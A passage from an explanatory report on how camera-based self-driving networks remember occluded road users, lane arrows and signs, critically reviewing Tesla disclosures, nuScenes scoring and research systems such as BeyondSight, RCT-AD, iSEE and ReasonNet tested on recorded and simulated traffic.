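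Repeatedly shifting a grid also blurs it. At 50 km/h the car moves 39 centimetres between images, which is not a whole number of half-metre cells, so the software has to average neighbouring cells each time it shifts the grid. After one second, this averaging alone would spread the content of a single cell over several metres of road. New images correct the blur where the road is in view, but not underneath the car or behind a lorry. Tesla's spatial grid appears to avoid most of this blur because the stored cells stay in place while the car moves across them.

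Memory can also preserve a mistake. If the network misreads a worn arrow and stores the result, a queue drops the error after a set number of entries, but a recurrent network can carry it forward and let it affect how later images are interpreted. Repeated looks correct random errors well but help less with an arrow that has lost half its paint, because every image shows the same damage.

These failures are hard to fix through training, partly because training clips are short. BEVFormer's standard training uses about two seconds of past images. Tesla said in 2021 that its clips for automatic labelling lasted 45 seconds to a minute. A clip of that length can't include both the approach to the arrow and a full minute at the light. A network may still learn to retain information for longer than its training clips, but developers have to test that separately.

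### What Tesla has disclosed since 2021

Tesla has since replaced this system with the end-to-end network described earlier. Elluswamy (October 2025) said in *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* that this network had been driving the cars for the last few years. He did not mention the queues or the spatial grid, so it is unclear whether Tesla kept them in some form.

Elluswamy gave the closest thing to a disclosed memory length when he spoke of a "30-second context or something like that". He was illustrating how much data the network might have to handle, not giving a specification. Notes on his slides, also titled *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, give the calculation: seven cameras, 36 images a second, five million pixels per image and 30 seconds of history, divided into patches of 5 by 5 pixels. Elluswamy put the total at two billion patches, or input tokens, but these factors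 come to about 1.5 billion. The other inputs on the slide are far too small to account for the difference, so the figures are evidently rough.

Elluswamy (2026) was more explicit when he repeated the example in June 2026, in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, saying that it was an illustration and "not the exact configuration". He used it to explain why the problem is hard on a computer that has to fit in a car and run on little power. Even if the cars used 30 seconds of history, the arrow would be gone halfway through a one-minute wait, unless the network also had a longer-lasting memory.

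Tesla's release plans describe the length of the network's input only in relative terms. Teslarati (2024) reported that in October 2024 the company listed "3x model context length scaling" among the upgrades planned for version 13 of FSD. Context length is the amount of input a network can take in at once, and Tesla did not say what length it was tripling. Electrek (2024) noted that the wide release that December came without the increase. Release notes for an Australian and New Zealand edition, in Tessie's *Version 2026.8.3.10*, still list the tripling as an upcoming improvement, along with better handling of camera occlusions. That edition may have lagged behind the software in American cars.

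Version 15, which Tesla began to release in November 2026, brought more detail about the network's size but not about its memory. According to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD v15's 'Reality View' has one complaint* (2026), a network with three billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) drives the car from a sequence of encoded camera images. The report doesn't give the length of the sequence. A separate network of about one billion parameters draws the view on the driver's screen and builds each picture partly from the one before. A hidden car that stays on the screen is therefore weak evidence that the driving network is still tracking it.

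The new version does have one lasting memory tied to places. If a driver twice cancels the car's slowdown for the same speed camera, the car saves the location and no longer slows there, according to the release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026). The saved location reflects a driver's preference, but a car could store a turn arrow or a speed limit in much the same way.

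A longer history also needs computer memory, which the network has to read many times a second. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said Tesla had cut the memory planned for its next car computer from 32 to 24 gigabytes because of cost. Teslarati's *Tesla's Unsupervised FSD future likely to bring Starlink to every model* quotes him as adding that 32 would be hard to use anyway because memory can be read only so fast. He did not connect this to how much of the past the network takes in.

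### Maps, radar and messages between vehicles

A stored map can supply the information in a lane arrow that the car has never seen, which onboard memory cannot do. If the car joins the end of a long queue that already covers the arrows, it can still look up the permitted directions for its lane in the map. To do this it must identify which lane it is in, but ordinary satellite positioning can be off by more than a lane's width. Cars that use detailed maps therefore match camera or lidar data to landmarks in the map.

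Maps go out of date when road crews move a lane or change a limit. One remedy is to have customers' cars report what they detect, as Mobileye does for lane-level maps. Tesla's release notes describe a narrower use, in which the fleet detects closed roads and the navigation routes other cars around them. In 2021 Tesla also combined 16 trips through the same place into one reconstruction of the road, but it said it did this to label training data, not to build a map it would have to maintain.

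Tesla's cars use maps. Elluswamy lists maps and navigation among the network's inputs, and his slide notes specify that these include the route for the next few miles. Tesla avoids depending on the centimetre-accurate maps that many robotaxi developers use. At the red light, it matters a good deal whether Tesla's navigation data reliably includes turn lanes, but the two talks don't cover this.

Radar's echo from under the vehicle ahead helps most when the hidden vehicle is still moving and starts to brake. It helps less when that vehicle has already stopped, because its echo then shows the same relative speed as echoes from the road surface, bridges and signposts. Many older systems discarded such echoes to avoid braking for a bridge. Newer radars with finer resolution are better at separating a stopped vehicle from these objects. A cyclist behind a van returns a much weaker echo than a car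 does.

Messages between vehicles could reveal the cyclist before the car's own sensors can detect her. In the simplest scheme, vehicles broadcast their position and speed about ten times a second. This scheme misses a cyclist without a transmitter, but the van could detect her with its own cameras and pass on her position. Traffic lights can also broadcast the junction's layout and the permitted directions for each lane, so the car would know which way the arrow points.

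The weakness of this approach is that few vehicles have the equipment. If one vehicle in ten can send and receive messages, only one pair in a hundred can communicate, and at three in ten only nine pairs in a hundred can, so the first buyers get little benefit. A three-metre error in a reported position can also put the cyclist in the wrong lane. A fast internet connection is not a substitute. Tesla's Cybercab has a satellite link, but Teslarati reports that Elluswamy said it is mainly for navigation, customer service and fleet management.

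### The argument over cameras alone

Tesla argues that extra sensors add errors as well as information. According to the patent on Justia, radar can produce phantom objects, lidar can make errors in some weather and complicates manufacturing, and more complex software can replace both. The patent also notes that people drive by vision. Karpathy's 2021 clips compared radar's speed measurements with estimates from the video network. The two agreed closely, while a network using single moments did much worse, so memory had replaced much of radar's function for vehicles in plain view.

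The critics' main argument is that radar or lidar provides a more independent check than a second camera network. If one network misses a visible obstacle, another processing the same pixels may well miss it too, whereas radar and lidar measure something different. If cameras miss one obstacle in 1,000, radar misses one in 100, and the misses are unrelated, both will miss only one obstacle in 100,000. Real failures overlap more than this, but the gain can still be large.

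Adding radar to cameras can cause more false alarms. If cameras cause one needless braking in 10,000 kilometres and radar causes ten, a car that brakes for either will brake needlessly eleven times. If it brakes only when both detect an obstacle, false alarms become rare, but it misses more obstacles than it would with cameras alone. Good software improves on both rules by weighting each signal according to how reliable it is at that moment. Tesla's objection is strongest against crude ways of combining sensors, and the radar in its older cars was simple.

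The dispute over camera-only cars matters less for hidden road users than the attention it gets suggests. A van blocks lidar as well as cameras, and a camera-only car can still use maps and messages. Losing the radar echo matters mainly in a cut-out, when the vehicle ahead leaves the lane and reveals what was in front of it.

A car that relies on software may not have a computer powerful enough to run better versions. Musk told investors in April 2026 that Teslas built before 2024 lack the memory for full autonomy, according to Axios' *Teslas are aging like old smartphones you can't upgrade* (2026). This followed years of assurances that cars made since 2019 had all the hardware they needed. He meant computer memory in general, and driver assistance demands less than full autonomy does. Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies autonomous-vehicle safety,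 told Axios that the problem will affect any privately owned autonomous car, because cars stay on the road for a decade or two after their computers become obsolete. A longer memory that Tesla develops for its newest computer may therefore never reach many of the cars now using FSD.

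## Tests on recorded driving data

Researchers usually test memory designs by running a network on camera images from recorded drives and comparing its output with labels that people have added. Every design faces the same traffic, so the designs are easy to compare. It is harder to decide what the network should report when a cyclist is behind a van. Under the usual rules for nuScenes, the dataset behind most of the results below, the network should often report no cyclist there.

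### How nuScenes scores detection

nuScenes contains 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore. According to *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026), the recordings come from six cameras covering the full horizon, a lidar with 32 beams and five radars. Annotators drew a three-dimensional box around each object twice a second, in ten classes that include cars, pedestrians and bicycles. Researchers train their networks on 700 scenes and usually report results for another 150, which hold 6,019 labelled moments and about 122,000 objects within range.

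A network outputs boxes, each with a class and a confidence. Under the rules in *nuScenes* (2019), a box is correct if its centre is within a set distance, measured along the ground, of the centre of a labelled object of the same class. The scoring software applies limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres.

The main score, mean average precision (mAP), rewards a network for finding objects and for not reporting things that aren't there. The software works through the network's boxes from most to least confident. At each point, precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of labelled objects found so far. Average precision is precision averaged over the levels of recall. Suppose a recording shows three cyclists and the network outputs three boxes, of which the first and third are correct. Precision is 1 when the network finds the first cyclist and 2/3 when it finds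 the second. It never finds the third, which counts as 0, so the average precision is 0.56. The mAP is the mean of the average precisions over all four distances and ten classes.

A second score, the nuScenes detection score (NDS), also covers how accurate the correct boxes are. It combines mAP with five errors, for position, size, orientation, velocity and attributes such as whether a car is parked:

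NDS = [5 · mAP + Σ(1 − min(1, error))] / 10

### Why networks learn to forget

The nuScenes annotators drew boxes around some objects that no lidar pulse or radar wave had reached. When MMDetection3D, a widely used toolkit for training object-detection networks, loads the nuScenes labels, it generally keeps only the boxes that contain at least one lidar or radar point.

Training therefore corrects a network that keeps reporting a cyclist after a van has hidden her, just as it would if the cyclist didn't exist, so the network learns to stop reporting her. The official scoring applies the same filter, so continuing to report her also lowers the network's score in the test. A network that correctly places eight visible cars and two hidden ones gets a precision of 80 per cent, while one that reports only the eight visible cars gets 100 per cent.

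*Offline Tracking with Object Permanence* (Liu and Caesar, 2023) identifies a related problem with tracking scores. The official software deletes the empty boxes, then fills the gap in each track with a straight line. If a car turned while out of sight, a correct estimate of its position can count as a false alarm.

The filter also uses the wrong sensor for judging a camera network, since lidar can miss an object simply because it is small or far away. A lidar with 32 beams spread over a vertical field of about 40 degrees has gaps of a metre between beams at a distance of 45 metres, so a traffic cone in plain view can fall between them. Hays, Ramanan and Kong (2022) found that almost half of the objects more than 50 metres away contained no lidar points. In *Tracking through Containers and Occluders in the Wild*, Van Hoorick, Tokmakov and colleagues (2023) instead call an object invisible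 when other objects cover at least 95 per cent of its pixels in the image, but their benchmark uses general videos rather than driving footage. nuScenes records how much of each object is visible to the cameras, but its lowest level runs from 0 to 40 per cent, so it mixes fully hidden objects with partly visible ones.

### BeyondSight's three-stage memory

*BeyondSight* (Papais, Wang and colleagues, 2026) changed both the network and the labels. It started from SparseDrive, a research network that uses camera images to detect road users, predict their movement and plan a path. SparseDrive carries records of detected objects from one moment to the next, much as StreamPETR does, but it loses track of road users who are fully hidden.

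BeyondSight updates each record in three stages:

1. **Prediction.** The network moves the previous records forward according to how each road user was travelling. It doesn't use the new images at this stage.
2. **Observation.** It combines these predictions with fresh candidates and compares them with the new images. Papais and colleagues train this stage only on visible road users, so that it doesn't learn to see people in the side of a van.
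3. **Fusion.** For each road user, the network keeps whichever version has the higher confidence, from prediction or from observation, and refines it.

When the van covers the cyclist, the confidence of the observed version drops, and the predicted version can replace it. The network also estimates whether she is currently visible, and the planner receives her record either way. However, the fusion rule can let an outdated record with high confidence override images that show an empty road.

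The extra stages add less than 5 per cent to the network's parameters. On a desktop graphics card, they slow the network from 6.1 to 6.0 frames a second.

### Labels for road users nobody could see

To train this memory, Papais and colleagues built nuScenes-Permanence, an extended set of labels. It raises the number of boxes from 932,000 to 1.33 million, an increase of 43 per cent. (They give the increase as 30 per cent, which is the added boxes' share of the new total.)

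About two-thirds of the additions, 266,000 boxes, are existing nuScenes labels that the standard filter would have removed. Another 11,000 fill gaps between a road user's disappearance and reappearance, using a smooth path that fits the position, heading and speed at both ends. The remaining 119,000 continue the tracks of road users who do not reappear before the scene ends. A forecasting network estimates their paths, but a simple formula replaces it when the road user was nearly stationary or the forecast is unreliable.

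Papais and colleagues checked the method by hiding parts of tracks the sensors had recorded, then reconstructing them. The average error was 0.14 metres for gaps of up to two seconds and 1.11 metres for gaps of four to six seconds. For the longest gaps, one reconstruction in ten was off by more than 3.2 metres. The average error was 0.05 metres for stationary objects, which account for over half of the reconstructed labels, and 1.09 metres for road users moving straight ahead.

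The check can't establish what people do while they are hidden. Papais and colleagues say that the benchmark covers roughly continuous movement and leaves out sudden hidden stops and turns. If the cyclist brakes behind the van and the recording ends before she comes out, her label may keep moving down the road while she stays behind the van. A network that makes the same mistake then gets full credit. The network and the label could easily agree, because the forecasting network used to make these labels is an adapted version of SparseDrive.

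Labels are more dependable when the road user comes back into view. Liu and Caesar's method matches the tracks before and after a gap and uses a lane map to fill in the path between them. In a test on vehicle tracks with six seconds removed, the average position error was 0.67 metres with the map and 0.71 without it. The method requires the position where the vehicle reappeared, so it can label recordings but can't run in a moving car.

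Because the extrapolated labels are uncertain, Papais and colleagues allow a larger distance when matching boxes to them. They add

αt + βvt + γat²

to the normal limit, where t is the time out of sight, and v and a are the road user's speed and acceleration when last observed. They fitted the coefficients α, β and γ separately for vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, using about 1.5 million reconstructed positions. For a pedestrian walking steadily at 1.5 m/s, the allowance after two seconds is nearly a metre, which turns the strictest limit of 0.5 metres into about 1.5. For a car that was doing 36 km/h, the speed term alone adds almost 8 metres after four seconds. With the loosest limit of 4 metres, a box nearly 12 metres from the labelled position could still count as correct. That is reasonable when the label itself may be wrong, but a planner could do little with a position that rough.

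### How well it remembers

BeyondSight scores 0.249 mAP on hidden road users, compared with 0 for SparseDrive. On visible road users the two models are nearly equal, at 0.421 and 0.415. Using a larger image network raises BeyondSight's score on hidden road users slightly, to 0.274.

SparseDrive correctly places some boxes on hidden road users, even though its starting mAP for them is 0. Its NDS for them is 0.255, and with no points from mAP, that score can only come from correctly matched boxes. nuScenes gives no credit for precision below 10 per cent, so false boxes probably far outnumbered the correct ones.

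False boxes, which match no real road user, remain BeyondSight's main weakness. When road users have been hidden for up to two seconds, it keeps track of 62 per cent of them, but 85 per cent of its boxes for hidden road users are false. After four to six seconds, it keeps track of 35 per cent, and 98 per cent of the boxes are false. A car that braked for all of these boxes would be undriveable, but many may have such low confidence that the planner gives them little weight.

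Papais and colleagues also ran an ablation, adding the parts one at a time to find out whether the labels or the memory made the difference.

| Training labels | Network | mAP, visible | mAP, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | SparseDrive | 0.415 | 0 |
| Standard | With prediction and fusion stages | 0.413 | 0 |
| Extended | SparseDrive | 0.403 | 0.021 |
| Extended | With prediction stage | 0.406 | 0.126 |
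| Extended | With prediction and fusion stages | 0.415 | 0.194 |
| Extended | Full BeyondSight | 0.421 | 0.249 |

The new memory doesn't help with hidden road users when the network is trained on the standard labels, because training still penalizes it for remembering them. With the extended labels but without the new memory, SparseDrive reaches only 0.021 and gets slightly worse at detecting visible road users. The large gain requires both the new memory and the extended labels. This is strong evidence that labels matter as much as design, so a carmaker can't judge a memory by its architecture alone.

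### Whether better memory changes the planned path

Remembering the cyclist is useful only if it changes how the car drives. Tests on recordings measure this in an open loop, which means the network plans a path, but the car and all other road users still move as they did in the recording. Planning error is the distance in metres between the planned position and the driver's actual position, averaged over the next one, two and three seconds. Collision rate is the percentage of planned positions that overlap with another road user.

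BeyondSight lowers the average planning error from 0.61 to 0.54 metres and the average collision rate from 0.08 to 0.07 per cent. At the three-second mark, where collisions are most common, the rate falls from 0.18 to 0.16 per cent, a difference of roughly one collision in 6,019 labelled moments.

The result looks much better on 600 samples that Papais and colleagues selected because a hidden, moving road user was about to come within 12 metres of the planned path. The collision rate on these samples halves, from 0.163 to 0.08. They give no unit for these rates, but they must be percentages. If 0.163 were a fraction, SparseDrive would collide in about 98 of the 600 samples, whereas a rate of 0.08 per cent over the whole validation set allows only about five collisions. As percentages, the rates mean about one collision and half a collision in 600 samples (averaging over three time horizons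 can produce a half), so the halving is based on almost no collisions. Planning error on the same samples falls from 0.64 to 0.56 metres, hardly more than the improvement over the full set.

Other differences between networks are just as unreliable. In a separate evaluation on the same data, described below, SparseDrive's collision rate was 0.10 per cent instead of 0.08, a difference twice the size of BeyondSight's improvement.

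Planning error, even when measured precisely, can reward the wrong behaviour. Suppose a network keeps track of the cyclist and plans to brake gently at 1 m/s², while the recorded driver, who hadn't noticed her, kept going. After three seconds the planned position is 4.5 metres short of the recorded one, which counts as a large error even though slowing down was sensible. A network that lost track of her and planned to keep going, as the driver did, would score better. The collision rate would reveal the mistake only if she rode into the planned path during those three seconds.

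### Deciding which memories to trust

*RCT-AD* (Dey, Yin and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness of memory, its tendency to carry bad information forward. The network stores up to six earlier bird's-eye-view grids and gives each new grid a reliability score between 0 and 1 before storing it. Confidence in the detected objects makes up 30 per cent of the score, agreement with the previous grid 25 per cent, stability of the tracked objects 20 per cent, certainty about the road layout 15 per cent, and image exposure and sharpness 10 per cent.

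A grid whose reliability reaches 0.85 goes into memory unchanged. If a grid scores lower, the network blends it with the most reliable stored grid, after correcting for the car's movement. The weights depend on the two reliabilities, so a current grid at 0.6 and a stored one at 0.9 contribute 40 and 60 per cent. The network repeats this until the result reaches 0.85. If it hasn't after a fixed number of attempts, the network uses the stored grid instead.

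RCT-AD scores an NDS of 0.556 with its smaller image network. It scores 0.481 with the memory but without the reliability check, and 0.520 with the check but without the memory. Dey and colleagues take this as evidence that memory needs filtering. They don't report a score with neither, so it isn't clear whether unfiltered memory is worse than no memory. The NDS also depends heavily on the threshold. It is only 0.486 at a threshold of 0.65, and they tested no threshold above 0.85.

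In planning, the smaller version has an error of 0.59 metres and a collision rate of 0.07 per cent, compared with 0.61 metres and 0.10 per cent for SparseDrive. The larger version's figures are 0.54 metres and 0.06 per cent.

These gains probably have little to do with hidden road users such as the cyclist behind the van. Dey and colleagues used the official scoring, which gives a network no credit for remembering a road user whom the lidar and radar can't detect. The reliability figure also describes the whole scene, so it should fall when the image is blurred or badly exposed, but not when a van hides a cyclist. The network would therefore store the grid without her as reliable. When a pedestrian suddenly steps out, the new grid disagrees with the previous one. If that pushes the reliability below the threshold, the network mixes in an older grid from before she appeared. Dey and colleagues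 tested neither situation. They acknowledge that they ran no tests with controlled degradation or in a closed loop, where the car's actions change what happens next, and they plan to do both.

### Learning from reappearance

A network that could learn from the moment a hidden object reappears would not need reconstructed labels. In *iSEE*, Paudel, Chhatkuli and colleagues (2026) trained a network this way, without any labels. The network represents a video as a fixed number of "slots", each of which follows one object or region.

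Each slot stores an object's appearance separately from its position. The network tracks how strongly the slot matches the current image and records the strongest match so far. If the match near the object's last position falls below half of that maximum, the network treats the object as hidden and stops updating its stored appearance. Updates resume when the match anywhere in the image rises above 90 per cent of the maximum. Until then, a small additional network keeps updating the estimated position. It learns by comparing its estimate with the place where the object reappears.

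Most of the tests used rendered scenes in which simple shapes pass behind one another or disappear under cones. With a fixed camera, iSEE assigned a reappearing object to its original slot after 86 per cent of occlusions, compared with 32 per cent for SlotContrast, the method it builds on. It scored 80.9 out of 100 for locating hidden objects, close to the 85.0 scored by a tracker trained with labels. With a moving camera, which is closer to a car's situation, iSEE scored 54.4 for objects hidden behind others, while the tracker scored 83.2.

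The rendered scenes also differ from traffic in how hidden objects move. A cone often carries the object underneath it, so a network does well if it learns that a hidden object moves with whatever covers it, but a cyclist behind a van usually moves independently of the van.

Real driving data provided much less evidence. In KITTI, an older driving dataset, Paudel and colleagues found 39 occlusions of cars, none longer than 2.2 seconds. iSEE returned the car to its original slot in 48.4 per cent of cases, SlotContrast in 29.0 per cent and the labelled tracker in 87.1 per cent. These percentages match 15, 9 and 27 cases out of 31, so eight of the occlusions were apparently not scored. With so few cases, iSEE's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 65 per cent. The test also checks only whether the network recognises the car afterwards, not whether the estimated position was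 right while the car was hidden, which is when a planner would need it.

Paudel and colleagues show several ways iSEE fails. A slot can switch to a similar-looking object, an error that would be hard to avoid in a row of similar cars. It can also stop holding an object that is still hidden and attach to another. The estimated position can drift away from a stationary object, or stay put while the object moves.

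### Memory for lanes and signs

Lane markings are easier to score fairly than road users. Mapping benchmarks on nuScenes take their labels from a map of the area, so a lane line is still labelled when a lorry covers it, and remembering it can improve a network's score. A predicted line is correct if its average distance from the real one is below a limit, typically 0.5, 1 or 1.5 metres, and average precision is then calculated much as it is for objects. However, the usual score combines covered and visible lines, so it doesn't show how much memory contributes.

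The clearest gains come from networks that store the road layout itself. MapTracker (2024), which selects earlier views by distance travelled, reported scores more than 8 per cent above previous methods. The lead was more than 19 per cent on a stricter measure that also requires each line to keep its identity over time. These figures reflect the whole design, including changes unrelated to the longer memory. The training and test drives in nuScenes also share many streets, so a network may do well partly because it saw the road in training.

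The 2026 results show smaller gains and are less direct evidence. BeyondSight's average precision for the lane map is 0.558, compared with 0.551 for SparseDrive. It does better on pedestrian crossings and road edges but slightly worse on lane dividers. BeyondSight adds memory for road users and not for the road, so these scores are weak evidence about remembering lanes. RCT-AD does store the whole grid, and its reliability and memory module raises the overlap between predicted and actual areas from 51.5 to 52.3 per cent. That score covers vehicles and pedestrians as well as lanes and drivable road.

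None of these benchmarks tests whether a system remembers signs. The ten object classes in nuScenes include traffic cones and barriers but no signs, and the standard lane-map scores cover dividers, edges and crossings but not turn arrows. OpenLane-V2, a 2023 benchmark, comes closer because it tests whether a network can find signs and traffic lights in the front camera's image and connect them to the right lanes. But it scores each moment separately, so a sign no longer counts once the car has passed it.

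To test whether a network remembers the turn arrow at the red light, a benchmark would have to keep the arrow's meaning in the labels until the car leaves the junction and require the network to output the directions allowed in the car's lane at each moment. It would also need recordings longer than the 20-second scenes in nuScenes, with more than a minute for the arrow and several minutes for a speed limit.

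## Tests in simulated traffic

A simulator tracks a cyclist's exact position even when a van hides her, so researchers can check a network's estimate of where she is without reconstructed labels. The tests can also run in a closed loop, where the car hits her if it brakes too late. Researchers can rerun the same encounter and change only her speed, the size of the van or the car's software.

Many of these tests use CARLA, an open-source simulator with artificial towns. Newer simulators rebuild real streets from recorded footage and add vehicles and people to them.

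### Building and repeating an encounter

One way to build a scene is to choose the warning time and work backwards. Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, start from the point where a pedestrian's path crosses the car's. For a warning time T, she should come into view when the centre of the car is at

u = c − L/2 − vT,

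where c is the position of the crossing point along the road, L is the car's length and v is its expected speed. Suppose the crossing point is 60 metres ahead and a 4.6-metre car approaches at 8 m/s. For a warning of 1.5 seconds, she has to appear when the car has travelled 45.7 metres. If she first walks three metres behind the van at 1.5 m/s, she must set off two seconds before that.

The schedule assumes that the car drives at the expected speed. A car that slows down before reaching the van gets more warning. This is a fair reward for caution, but it means that two cars in the same scene may face different tests.

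The pedestrian's speed can decide the result of a test. Wang and colleagues used a CARLA scene in which pedestrians cross from behind a parked truck at 1 m/s. In *LANTERN* (2026), a set of CARLA scenes, the pedestrian runs out at 3 m/s. If the gap between the hiding vehicle and the car's path is one metre, the faster pedestrian crosses it in a third of a second instead of a full second. LANTERN also includes a cut-out, and it pairs each dangerous scene with a harmless one. The harmless pedestrian scene keeps the hiding vehicle but removes the pedestrian, which reveals software that brakes for every parked van.

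Whether the pedestrian was visible earlier also matters. *Reinforcement Learning Enhancement Using Vector Semantic Representation and Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) describes two versions of a crossing scene. In one, the car's camera briefly captures the pedestrian before a stationary vehicle hides her. In the other, she is hidden until she steps out, so memory of earlier frames can't help.

Repeating an encounter with different warning times can show that a planner avoided a collision by luck. In *OnCue*, Ma, Song and colleagues (2026) inserted hidden road users into recorded traffic and varied the warning time from one to three seconds. In encounters with hidden cyclists, a planner called PDM-Closed collided 59.1 per cent of the time with one second of warning and 5.5 per cent with three. LatentDriver, a planner trained on driving data, collided more often with the longer warning. In many of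 the short-warning encounters, it had apparently driven past before the cyclist arrived. Shorter warnings also required the cyclist to ride faster to cover the same distance, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of warning time.

Ma and colleagues also checked which collisions were avoidable. Their software tried up to 1,316 combinations of braking and steering from the moment the road user appeared. Fifty-six collisions disappeared when they made the hiding vehicle transparent, so these would normally be attributed to occlusion. In 35 of them, a safe manoeuvre was still available after the road user came into view. The search used perfect knowledge of how everyone would move, so a real car would have fewer chances to avoid a collision.

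### ReasonNet and its occlusion benchmark

In *ReasonNet*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2023) built a driving network with a memory and created a set of CARLA scenes to test it. The network uses a lidar as well as four cameras, so its scores don't apply directly to a camera-only car.

The memory has two buffers of bird's-eye-view features. The short-term buffer holds four recent entries. When an entry drops out, the network copies to the long-term buffer only the cells that probably contain an object and those it has used often. Objects occupy only about 7 per cent of the map in Shao and colleagues' CARLA data, so this saves a lot of space.

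A second part, called global reasoning, links the detected objects and their surroundings in a graph and learns how they affect one another. It outputs the probability that each cell of the map will be occupied over the next two seconds, including cells out of view. Like the People as Sensors methods, it can use braking trucks as evidence of something hidden ahead. The car makes an emergency stop if its outline overlaps an area that is probably occupied.

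The benchmark, Driving in Occlusion Simulation (DOS), has four scenes with 25 cases each. The table gives the percentage of successful runs for the full network and for versions with parts removed.

| Scene | No memory | Short-term memory only | No global reasoning | Full network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian disappears between parked cars, then steps out | 22 | 32 | 28 | 63 |
| Vehicles ahead brake for a pedestrian the car can't see | 28 | 58 | 34 | 73 |
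| An oncoming truck intermittently hides traffic during a left turn | 26 | 40 | 29 | 80 |
| Trucks ahead brake for a hidden vehicle running a red light | 25 | 55 | 27 | 70 |

Long-term memory helps most in the parked-car and left-turn scenes, where the hidden road user may have been visible earlier. It raises the average success rate in those scenes from 36 to 71.5 per cent, compared with a rise from 56.5 to 71.5 per cent in the other two.

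The figures for global reasoning are harder to interpret. Without it, success in the parked-car scene falls to 28 per cent, even with the memory still in place. One likely reason is that removing it also removes the occupancy map, and with it one of the car's triggers for an emergency stop. Shao and colleagues also trained the network on five cases of each scene and tested it on the other 20, so the tests involved the same kinds of danger as the training.

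On longer, ordinary CARLA routes, the memory cut collisions from 0.18 to 0.11 per kilometre, but the car got stuck more often, 0.07 times per kilometre instead of 0.03. These rates varied a good deal between runs. In November 2022, ReasonNet led CARLA's public leaderboard with a driving score of 79.95; the next entry scored 76.18.

### Where CARLA scores stand

The driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) lists the penalties, including 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light.

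Scores on DOS have risen quickly. *ReasonPlan* (2025) compared six driving models, none of them trained on DOS, and their average driving scores ranged from 57 to 78. *PerlAD* (2026) raised the best average to 86.83, with at least 85 in every scene. PerlAD takes its perception design from SparseDrive, which loses track of fully hidden road users. However, it learns how fast to drive by trial and error in predicted traffic, with penalties for collisions. Its higher scores therefore probably come more from how it chooses its speed than from better memory of hidden road users.

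These scores aren't comparable with ReasonNet's success rates, and they can make a model look safer than it is. In the parked-car scene, ReasonPlan completed 99.8 per cent of the route on average, with an average penalty factor of 0.68. If every penalty was for hitting one pedestrian, the car hit somebody in about 64 per cent of runs. On the same assumption, and if PerlAD always finished the route, its score of 87.71 in that scene means it hit somebody in about a quarter of runs.

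Bench2Drive, the most common CARLA suite in recent work, covers driving more broadly, with 220 short routes and 44 kinds of scenario. SparseDrive completes 16.7 per cent of the routes without an infraction and PerlAD 57.3 per cent. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) reports 72.0 per cent, which appears to be the best result by March 2026. It also cautions that models have already trained in the test towns, and that each route is only about 150 metres long with a single dangerous event. Such routes are too short to test whether a car remembers a speed limit for several kilometres.

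The scoring rules also differ in how much they penalize caution. CARLA's older rules multiply the score by 0.7 each time a car drives too slowly. Bench2Drive's own rules report speed separately, so a car that slows down beside parked vans keeps more of its driving score.

Two newer suites address some of these gaps. *Safe2Drive* (2026) adds 15 routes with hidden road users, including a child behind a bus and a construction worker behind a construction vehicle. *Fail2Drive* (2026) varies the position, angle and type of a parked vehicle that partly blocks the lane. CARLA's standard version of this scenario always puts the vehicle in the same position, so a model can pass by learning that one layout.

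### Streets rebuilt from footage

Luo and colleagues rebuilt 140 nuScenes scenes using Gaussian splatting, a technique that represents a street as many small, soft-edged blobs of colour. Software can then render the street from viewpoints the original cameras never had. They inserted a parked vehicle and a pedestrian who steps out from behind it, usually with 1.1 to 2 seconds of warning at the expected speed. They then tested three camera-based driving models before and after extra training.

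The first round of extra training was open-loop and used prepared examples of good driving. The second was closed-loop, so the models also learned from the results of their own driving. The table shows closed-loop results, as percentages, for 163 pairs of scenes, each pair with one scene that includes the pedestrian and one that doesn't.

| Model | Extra training | Hit the pedestrian | Passed safely | Progress with no pedestrian |
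|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | None | 35.6 | 59.5 | 94.8 |
| AutoVLA | Open-loop | 74.9 | 22.7 | 97.8 |
| AutoVLA | Open-loop, then closed-loop | 12.3 | 78.5 | 91.5 |
| ReCogDrive | None | 43.6 | 15.3 | 74.7 |
| ReCogDrive | Open-loop | 9.8 | 42.9 | 78.8 |
| ReCogDrive | Open-loop, then closed-loop | 4.9 | 85.9 | 95.4 |
| LAW | None | 0 | 0 | 4.1 |
| LAW | Open-loop | 0 | 22.7 | 98.5 |
| LAW | Open-loop, then closed-loop | 1.8 | 42.3 | 96.2 |

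Open-loop tests can be misleading. AutoVLA's first round of training raised its open-loop collision-free rate from 26.1 to 57.9 per cent, but when it controlled the car, it hit the pedestrian twice as often as it had before the training. LAW had no collisions before the extra training because it barely moved.

The training mostly taught AutoVLA and ReCogDrive to slow down before reaching the parked vehicle. In open-loop tests, AutoVLA's score for this rose from 0.10 to 0.58, while its score for braking harder once the pedestrian appeared rose only from 0.09 to 0.12. The stopping-distance calculations also support slowing down early. But the models must also learn when not to brake. When Luo and colleagues left the pedestrian-free scenes out of ReCogDrive's training, its collision-free rate rose from 75 to 94 per cent, but its progress on an empty road fell from 67 to 22 per cent.

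Driving models also have much room to improve in other tests on rebuilt streets. In *Controllable and Photorealistic Pedestrian Risky Motion Generation for End-to-End Driving Safety Evaluation* (2026), the average score of seven models fell from 88.8 to 47.4 when pedestrians moved dangerously near the car, though these pedestrians weren't necessarily hidden. *DriveZero* (2026) reports a leading average score of 46.6 for general driving on HUGSIM, a public simulator that also uses rebuilt streets.

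### What caution costs

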